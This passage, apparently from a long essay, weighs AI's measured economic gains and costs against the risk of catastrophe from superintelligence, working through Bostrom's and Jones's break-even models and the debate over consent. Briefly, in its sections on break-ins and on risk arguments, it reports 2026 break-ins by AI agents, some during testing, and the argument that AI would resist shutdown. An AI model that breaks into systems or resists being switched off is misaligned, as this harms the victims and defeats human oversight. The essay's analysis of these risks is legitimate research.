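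*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

National figures are also inconclusive. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate for a single quarter, and quarterly rates fluctuate. Output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier, above the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019 but slightly below the 2.2% average since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect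 on productivity growth was still small and that the recent pickup probably had older causes.

### Data centres and their neighbours

The largest measured cost is the construction of data centres. *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (The Next Web, 2026) put the 2026 capital spending of the five biggest builders above $650 billion. Tom's Hardware reported another count, in which four companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Some of this spending is for ordinary computing rather than AI.

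If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, a $650 billion investment has to bring in about $171 billion a year after running costs. Each further year of such spending adds a similar requirement. The $171 billion is close to what American consumers gained in March, but that gain does not offset the requirement. Consumers keep their surplus, so investors have to earn their return from what customers pay. Existing data centres also produced that surplus, so the new ones should be judged by what they add. However, the consumer figure leaves out companies and the rest of the world, where much of the return may come from.

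This spending on data centres is a cost in a cost-benefit comparison, because the same money and engineers could have built something else. It also raises gross domestic product (GDP) in countries that make the equipment, but that increase is a poor measure of the equipment's value. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP* reports that Canadian businesses are also buying more AI equipment, but that three-quarters of it comes from abroad and economists at the Royal Bank of Canada put the net effect on GDP at about zero. The equipment may be just as useful in Canada as in a country that makes it.

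Carollo and colleagues found that data-centre construction had also pushed up the price of memory chips, which are used in phones and laptops. Part of the extra cost to buyers of these devices is a transfer to chipmakers.

AI's electricity use imposes costs on outsiders mainly through emissions and the price of extending the grid. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their demand would more than double by 2030, chiefly because of AI. It put the emissions from that electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency valued the harm from one tonne at $190 in 2023. At that value, the emissions from all data centres, including those not used for AI, cause about $34 billion of harm a year. Harm on the 2024 scale would therefore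 be smaller than the consumer gains even if AI caused all of it. But the people harmed by warming are mostly not the people who gain, and the $34 billion does not include what households near a data centre may pay for new power lines.

### Young workers

Using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed jobs. This estimate allows for shocks that hit whole firms. In an August 2026 update, they put these young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

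Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* summarises the disagreement. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that the fall in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations did not come from the firms that had adopted chatbots. An Australian government report found that entry-level employment had mostly held up. Some researchers blame working from home, which makes it harder to train and supervise new staff.

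The Danish result is strong evidence against the idea that firms stop hiring juniors once they buy a chatbot. It is weaker evidence against other ways AI could reduce hiring. Firms may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, and firms without AI may lose business to those that have it. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected that it would.

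The cost to society of a lost job depends on what the worker does next. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earned $50,000 a year with a system that costs $20,000. If she immediately finds equally productive work, society gets the old output for $20,000 and her new output as well. If she spends the year unemployed, society has paid $20,000 for output it would have had anyway, although the company has saved $30,000. A junior worker who is never hired also misses the training that would have made her a senior one, and her later employers bear part of that loss.

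The evidence on who gains at work is also split. In a trial with more than 5,000 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by about 30% among the least experienced, Social Europe reports. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined 30 million commits by 160,000 programmers and found that senior programmers captured nearly all the gains. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that such differences could arise because everyone in a trial gets the tool, while outside trials people choose whether to use it, and skilled people may be more likely to. If so, training could spread the gains more widely.

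Owners may gain more than either group. Labour's share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

### Break-ins by AI agents

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 created work for outsiders. After an agent enters an organisation's systems, the organisation has to work out what the agent read or changed, even if the agent took nothing. The developer learns from the test, but the productivity studies don't include the work left for the victim.

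The total repair bill is probably small compared with the consumer gains. But deciding whether to continue requires weighing the expected harm from running such agents, including the chance that a break-in goes worse than these did. Engineers likewise treat a near miss at a road junction as evidence of what the next driver may suffer, even though it did no damage. Nobody can estimate the expected harm well from a handful of cases.

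### Are the benefits oversold, or only late?

Sceptics can now use data to argue that AI tools are less valuable than their sellers claim. If the tools were that valuable, several years of use should have raised companies' earnings or the economy's productivity, but most executives see no such effect. Programmers write far more code but release only somewhat more software, and people do not use more software. Users' enthusiasm is weak evidence because they misjudge how much time they save. The sceptics conclude that investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a modest convenience.

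Their opponents argue that a valuable technology can take more than a few years to pay off. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The usual precedent is electricity. American factories began to electrify in the 1880s, but measurable gains in national productivity did not appear until the 1920s, according to the business blog IP Carrier (2026), which draws on a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work.

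Such reorganisation can even make productivity look worse at first. A company that spends a year retraining its staff uses working hours but produces no extra output that statisticians count. Once the new methods work, output rises without the same expense, and measured productivity rises by more than the true gain. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

History shows that a technology's benefits can be delayed, but not that AI's benefits are merely delayed. People remember electricity because it succeeded, and in its first few years a technology that never delivers benefits looks the same as one that delivers them late. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that the typical firm had mostly bought AI subscriptions and made little of the investment in equipment that accompanied earlier technologies. Such cheap adoption may bring the benefits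 sooner, since cloud companies have already bought the machines, or it may mean that most firms are not making the changes needed to benefit.

Evidence over the next few years could help decide between the two views. If the benefits are delayed, firms that reorganised early should increasingly out-earn similar firms that did not. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers have fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of other respondents, which fits this prediction. But well-run companies may be better at both redesign and profit. He and colleagues found a clearer sign of delay, as the effect on pull requests grew from 1.51-fold after three months of use to 1.99-fold after nine. Pull requests are not finished products, though, so a similar rise in releases that people use would be stronger evidence.

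Executives surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. That forecast can be checked around the end of 2028. If nine in ten still report no effect then, the argument that the gains are merely delayed will be much weaker. McKinsey's respondents have already been wrong about job cuts by a factor of more than two.

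### Forecasts, and systems that do not exist

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.5% to the economy in total over a decade, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic projects growth of 10–20% a year, according to a summary of a talk at Princeton (2026). Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that output will be 1.5% higher by 2035, which is much closer to Acemoglu's estimate.

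Some of the disagreement about AI's effect on productivity comes from different estimates of three numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with that of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula. The formula multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of those worth automating and by the average cost saving. Acemoglu's main inputs were about 20%, 23% and 14%, which give a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years, and he lowered the result further because the remaining tasks are harder. Inputs of 60%, 50% and 23% give 6.9% over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year. Researchers can measure all three inputs as adoption spreads.

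No plausible inputs to the formula produce Amodei's figure of 10–20% annual growth. Even if AI cut the cost of every task by 40% within ten years, the formula would yield about 3.4% a year. Growth as fast as Amodei's figure requires AI that does something other than make existing work cheaper, such as running research largely by itself. Amodei and those who promise cures for most diseases are forecasting the effects of systems that nobody has built yet.

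The measured benefits are little help in deciding whether to build AGI. If every developer stopped at today's models, Americans would keep their $183 billion of consumer surplus, and programmers would keep their tools. A case for AGI therefore has to rest on what it would add to today's AI. Researchers struggle to measure even the gain from one existing model to the next. When He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three releases of better models, they found an equally large effect for a fake release date in a month with no launch.

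The disappointing figures do not apply to AGI either. Human review limits what AI adds to software today, but AGI, by definition, could do the reviewing too. If it did, gains might no longer be held to 30%, but there might also be no people checking its work for mistakes.

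## How much risk of catastrophe could the benefits justify?

Nobody has measured the benefits of superintelligence, because nobody has built it. The largest benefit its supporters hope for is much longer life. Altman ruled out catastrophic risk but never said how small the chance of a catastrophe would have to be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, have built models to calculate the highest acceptable chance. Their results range from zero to above 90%, depending on the assumptions.

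### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says developers are "playing Russian roulette with humanity" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age.

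Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation she may have several months left. The operation could kill her on the table, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. His argument runs as follows:

1. Without superintelligence, people now alive will die after about 40 more years on average.
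2. If superintelligence goes well, they will live far longer, and probably better.
3. A choice is better for them if it raises their life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life.
4. So launching superintelligence is better for them unless it is very likely to kill them.

Critics have mostly attacked the third premise, which takes the person-affecting view. Bostrom adopts that view for the purposes of the paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work. The comparison with surgery also depends on the person-affecting view, because other people live on when a patient dies in surgery, whereas a failed launch would kill everybody and leave no later generations.

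### The break-even risk

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He then assumes that a superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

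(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general rule lets the quality of life change too. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If superintelligence cured some diseases but did not stop ageing, and people with 40 years left gained only 20 more, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67%. Without that improvement, people would need to gain only four and a half years to break even at a 10% risk of killing everyone. World life expectancy rose by more than that between 2000 and 2019 without any need to risk extinction.

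The 97% figure depends heavily on counting a year of life in the 31st century as much as one next year. Economists often discount later years. At a 3% annual rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as one today. Discounting at this rate adds 0.03 to both death rates in the rule, which cuts the break-even risk from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk is 72%.

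Bostrom's last adjustment allows for extra years being worth less to people who already have many. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He uses a curve from health economics on which doubling your remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so the gamble is worth taking only if your chance of surviving is above 60%. When he combines this curve with discounting and a better quality of life, his formulas give a break-even risk of about 61%.

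### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, developers could wait and make the system safer first. In the timing model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the expected loss of life from waiting, which is roughly the 2.5% who die multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them.

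Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk and costs about 1.95 points, so a short wait is just worthwhile. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the starting risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, about 0.105 when the risk falls by a tenth each year. A negative result means launching now. To discount future years, add the discount rate to *m*₀ + *r* in the top line. These are the delays for six cases, with and without a 3% discount rate:

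| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 20%, discounted | Starting risk 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

When safety research is slow, waiting achieves little, so in the undiscounted model it is best to launch immediately even when there is a 50% chance of killing everyone. When research is fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. The long waits mostly occur at intermediate research speeds. With discounting, the optimal wait is 29 years in one case because a 50% risk exceeds the 44% break-even point, so launching now would be worse than never launching.

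The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the population. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, but it will take decades to reach 2.5%. If it is about 1% when the decision comes, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year is roughly nine years, instead of eight months. Bostrom chose a constant rate for simplicity, but his preference for short delays depends partly on it.

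### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess how well their methods will work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it, modify it and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

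On these assumptions, a pause of months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it is usually best. It can also be worth speeding up the work that leads to AGI, to reach the productive period sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This argument is the accelerationists' best, because someone who cares a great deal about safety could accept it.

Tests add a further reason to pause, because developers can wait if the results are bad. In Bostrom's example, developers think the system's risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. They run the first test after safety research has cut the risk by a fifth, to an average of 40%. A system's chance of failing the test equals its risk, so by Bayes' rule a pass lowers the average to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. One pass is therefore weak evidence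 that a system is safe enough, and Bostrom accepts that such tests can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

His model assumes that the system can cause a catastrophe only after developers deploy it. The break-ins of 2026 count against this because they happened during tests, before deployment. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, pausing once the system is finished is itself dangerous. Finishing it sooner, with less safety research done, may then be a mistake.

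Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several concern enforcement. He also says that a medical breakthrough against ageing would greatly reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. If deaths from ageing were going to fall by 90% within five years, a wait of 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of nine and a half years does now.

### What extra wealth is worth

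Bostrom's results come mostly from longer life, but Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, began with income. He imagined a planner who chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a risk *δ* of human extinction.

The planner should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the lives it puts at risk. Americans' choices about small risks suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. If *v* is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, the planner keeps going while *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, and stops when

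*v* = *g*/*δ*.

Jones set *g* at 10% a year, about five times normal American growth, and *δ* at 1%, a figure he says he made up for illustration. With these values, the planner should continue until *v* rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption. For *v* to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1% risk a year is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of ending humanity.

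The result is sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so she should not run the AI at all. Her decision switches at 1.67%.

Economists often assume that extra money loses value faster than that. They measure the speed with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If *γ* is 2 and we count today's consumption as 1, the wellbeing from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. That equals 6 today, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, making a year of life a sixth better. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If *γ* is 3, she stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

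The models also imply that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because extra money does more for them. At a yearly risk of 2%, someone with logarithmic utility would want to run the AI if she consumed less than about $14,700 a year.

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk taken on the day the planner adopts AI. Jones also assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest extinction risk the planner should accept. In the last two columns, consumption becomes infinite immediately.

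| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figures follow from Jones's formulas. Longer lives matter so much because, unlike extra dollars, extra years of good life don't lose value as they add up. His planner discounts the future at an effective 1% a year, and the 1% death rate makes people less likely to live to see each later year, so each year counts for 2% less than the one before. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That alone justifies a risk of about 25%.

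For anyone who doubts logarithmic utility, wealth alone, even if infinite, justifies a risk of a few percent at most. The case for accepting more risk depends almost entirely on longer life. If we put Bostrom's 1,400-year lives into Jones's model, with *γ* at 2 and growth at 10%, the highest acceptable risk is about 50%. This is below 97% mainly because Jones's planner discounts the future.

Jones also tried discounting the future much less. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy an endless future. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result assumes that humanity must take the risk now or never gain the longer lives. Jones admits that waiting until the risk is lower may be better, but his models don't include that option.

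### Counting later generations

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for delay, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Taking the impersonal view, he argued that humanity could last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years (one percent of a billion). In a 2013 paper quoted in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom went further and valued cutting that risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives.

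The same numbers can support launching now or waiting. Suppose we can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait 50 years and launch with a 2% risk. On the person-affecting view, with Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan and death rate, launching now gives each living person an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. Waiting gives 422, because 71% of them would die before the launch. Even if half of the people alive today survived the 50 years, waiting would give today's population an average of only about 730 more years, so on this view we should launch now.

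Suppose humanity could last a billion years with eight billion people alive at a time. Launching now gives it an expected 800 million years, and waiting gives it 980 million. On the impersonal view, we should wait, because the extra 180 million years far outweigh a 50-year delay in the benefits.

Waiting would be better even if humanity could otherwise expect to last far less than a billion years. Any expected future longer than about 270 years would be enough, even if the 50 years of waiting were worth nothing.

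Most people care about both the living and future generations. Launching now gives the living about 700 extra years each, or 5.6 trillion years in total. Waiting adds about 1.4 million trillion years of life in later generations. Someone who valued a year of a future person's life at four millionths of a year of a living person's would therefore choose to wait. Counting life-years for existing people can show what they would gain, but even slight concern for future generations reverses the conclusion that launching now is better.

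The impersonal view sometimes favours building sooner, because a superintelligence might prevent other disasters that could end humanity during the wait. In the example, waiting is the worse choice if the risk of extinction from those disasters is above about 0.4% a year. If it is 0.1% a year, waiting 50 years to cut the risk from AI by 90% is worthwhile only if the risk from AI would otherwise be above about 5.4%. Estimates of the other risks are as uncertain as estimates of the risk from AI.

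### What life-years leave out

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, calls Bostrom's accelerationist conclusion "abhorrent". He objects that the paper counts people's wellbeing but ignores most of what they want, such as for their grandchildren to live and humanity to continue after they die. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

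The guess about average people may be right, but he cites no survey. Defenders of Bostrom's approach reply that people behave as if they care mainly about themselves and those close to them. They point out that birth rates are falling and that governments spend far more on today's voters than on distant generations. But people who care less about their descendants than about themselves can still care much more than four millionths as much. Governments also plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, which would be pointless if nobody cared about the people who will live then.

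Häggström also correctly says that the model sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom. In the undiscounted model, this happens only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, which would make the research nearly useless. People who believe research is that ineffective may doubt that anyone could align a superintelligence at all.

Bostrom and Jones both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Critics of Bostrom's 97% figure ask whether we would kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse, but the trade is worthwhile under the simple model. By most people's standards, a 97% chance that everyone dies is even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

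Bostrom has replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to reject the killing, but the life expectancy calculation omits them, so they are also reasons to doubt that it should settle the original question. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, and that this would lower his limits.

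Other critics doubt that everyone would get the extra life, or get it quickly. In the simple model, if the treatments took 20 years to reach people, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 95%, because the delay is short compared with 1,400 years of life. Limited access would lower it far more. If only 5% of people ever received the treatments and the others lived out their normal 40 years, the break-even risk would be 63%. If 1% received them, it would be 25%. Bostrom assumes throughout that a successful launch benefits everybody.

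Bostrom's model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A system that obeyed a dictator might condemn people to centuries of misery. If each year of such a life were ten times as bad as a good year is good, even a 9% chance of it would make launching worse than never launching. Bostrom also errs when he suggests that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, on the grounds that such a system might not kill everyone. People who survived under a hostile superintelligence would not necessarily get its medicine.

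Bostrom has responded to the broader charge that he chose the wrong moral view. He says he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a complicated ethics, and thinks it worth working out separately what each part implies. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out because the paper was already long. He also writes in the paper that it supports no particular policy.

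Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom tell critics that the advice is only the result of a calculation and not his own recommendation. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and putting off the other. But Bostrom is open about considering only existing people. He put "Existing People" in the subtitle, and he repeats the restriction in the conclusion just before he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". A philosopher can also reasonably examine one moral view at a time, as Bostrom did with the opposite view in 2003, although it would be a mistake to base a policy on either paper alone.

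### How likely is catastrophe?

These limits are useful only if we can compare them with the actual risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he made the estimate while supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company in protest. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger gave the figure as his personal view and said the risk from today's models is low.

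The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." His agreement adds little evidence, because he was assessing a figure already in the news and did not claim to have calculated his own.

Surveys collect more opinions, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between states, reports a typical median of about 5% for extinction. It also reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In an earlier survey in 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It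 asked others for the chance that this happens because humans fail to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, and at least one of these medians does not reflect careful estimates.

Opinions also differ between groups of experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012–13 that asked what would follow if machines reached human-level ability. Participants in two conferences, on the theory of AI and on AGI, gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 18% and 24%, while Greek AI researchers and a group of the most cited authors in the field gave it 6% and 8%. The difference may arise because people who think AI is especially dangerous are more likely to attend conferences about its long-term future, or because the theorists have thought about the problem more, but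 the survey can't show which.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that people should stop giving probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI. He points out that when an expert says 10%, the public takes it as an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. An epidemiologist can base a forecast on earlier epidemics, whereas Hubinger's forecast rests on arguments about systems that do not exist.

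Gold is right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. But people still have to decide without one, and anyone who builds or bans a system implicitly judges whether its risk is acceptable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but explains that even a 0.1% cut in the risk would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a reason to study the risk even without a reliable estimate.

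The arguments behind high estimates are contested as well. One common argument is that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve the goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges this argument, and adds that if the danger is doubtful, work on poverty or climate change becomes relatively more attractive. In another challenge, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish superintelligence that can trade with humans or rob them. If it is patient, it spares them, because it can't steal what they have not yet produced. But this gives people little protection if the superintelligence could use their land and energy more productively without them.

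The journalist Carl Franzen argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that any AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AIs to help them fight back. The first claim is doubtful, since a person can be very clever without valuing others. The second assumes that the other AIs would stay on our side. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to kill one another, a danger that Hubinger's figure may not include.

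The uncertainty matters because the best choice in the models can change within the range of these estimates. In Jones's first model, with logarithmic utility, the planner would run the AI for about 35 years if the risk were 10% over a decade (about 1.05% a year), but would not run it at all if the risk were 16%. Hubinger said only "more than 10%", so his estimate is compatible with either choice. The survey median of 5% is slightly above the 4.9% that Jones's second model allows for faster growth when *γ* is 2, and far below the 29% it allows if people also live twice as long. For estimates between 5% and 25%, the decision therefore depends less on which estimate is right than on whether AI would lengthen lives and whether we could get longer lives some other way.

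## Consent and the burden of proof

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent. If a woman refuses an operation that would probably give her twenty more good years, the surgeon may think, perhaps rightly, that she is making a mistake, but he still may not sedate her and operate. The expected benefit to her does not give him authority over her body.

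A total of gains and losses also doesn't show who is harmed for whose benefit. If a company put a drug in a town's water supply that saved 50 people and killed five others, the five would have died for their neighbours' benefit without agreeing to it. Launching superintelligence could wrong people in both ways, because it would expose people to a risk they would have refused, and some of them might never share in the benefits.

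### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. He says the AI case is worse because nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he was putting at risk.

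The comparison assumes that the passengers have little to gain from the jump. If one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, the family might tell the driver to jump, but the driver should still ask them first. Bostrom thinks humanity is in roughly that family's position.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The risks may not be independent, since a single flaw in training methods could cause all of them. In that case, each release that people survive is some evidence that the flaw is absent. Aaronson can also accept a 2%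 risk only for himself, and his choice does not commit a neighbour who would accept none.

### A majority of humanity

In medicine, a patient who understands the risks can refuse, and her refusal is final. Häggström concedes that this rule cannot govern large engineering projects, because a single refusal would stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would end. But without individual vetoes, some people must bear a risk they rejected, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understand it. He thinks companies need this consent even if no catastrophe follows, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society.

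In his 2026 essay against Bostrom's paper, Häggström considers it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he says even he might find excessive.

A majority vote is closer to authorisation than to the consent a patient gives a surgeon, because a body with the right to decide for everyone makes the decision and the losers have to live with it. In 1978 Austria voted on whether to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The "no" side won by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the station has never run. Had the "yes" side narrowly won, nearly half the voters would have had to accept a risk they had just rejected. The vote also had no force abroad, and Austrian governments have spent decades protesting against Czech reactors near the border.

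Losing voters usually accept defeat partly because they can win next time. Nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone, which is a good reason to demand more than a bare majority. But Häggström does not say how much more. If a "solid" majority meant two-thirds, some 2.7 billion people could still be opposed. About two billion people are under 15 and could not vote, though they have the most years to lose. No institution could hold the vote anyway. In the United Nations General Assembly, the closest body to one that could, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's.

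### Nobody voted for electricity

Critics answer that humanity has never consented to anything in this way. Nobody polled the world before engineers introduced electricity or cars, and both have killed many bystanders. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people endanger one another every day by driving to work or talking to someone while carrying the flu. He concludes that "risking the death of others cannot itself be the end of the argument".

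He is right about that, but the everyday risks are far smaller. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, so a 20-mile trip has roughly a one-in-four-million chance of killing anyone, and the victim is often the driver. A 1% risk of extinction gives each person on Earth a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. Drivers also impose their risk on one another and share the benefit, under traffic laws that voters can change. Electricity spread town by town, so people could learn from fires in neighbouring towns, whereas no one would be left to learn from an extinction.

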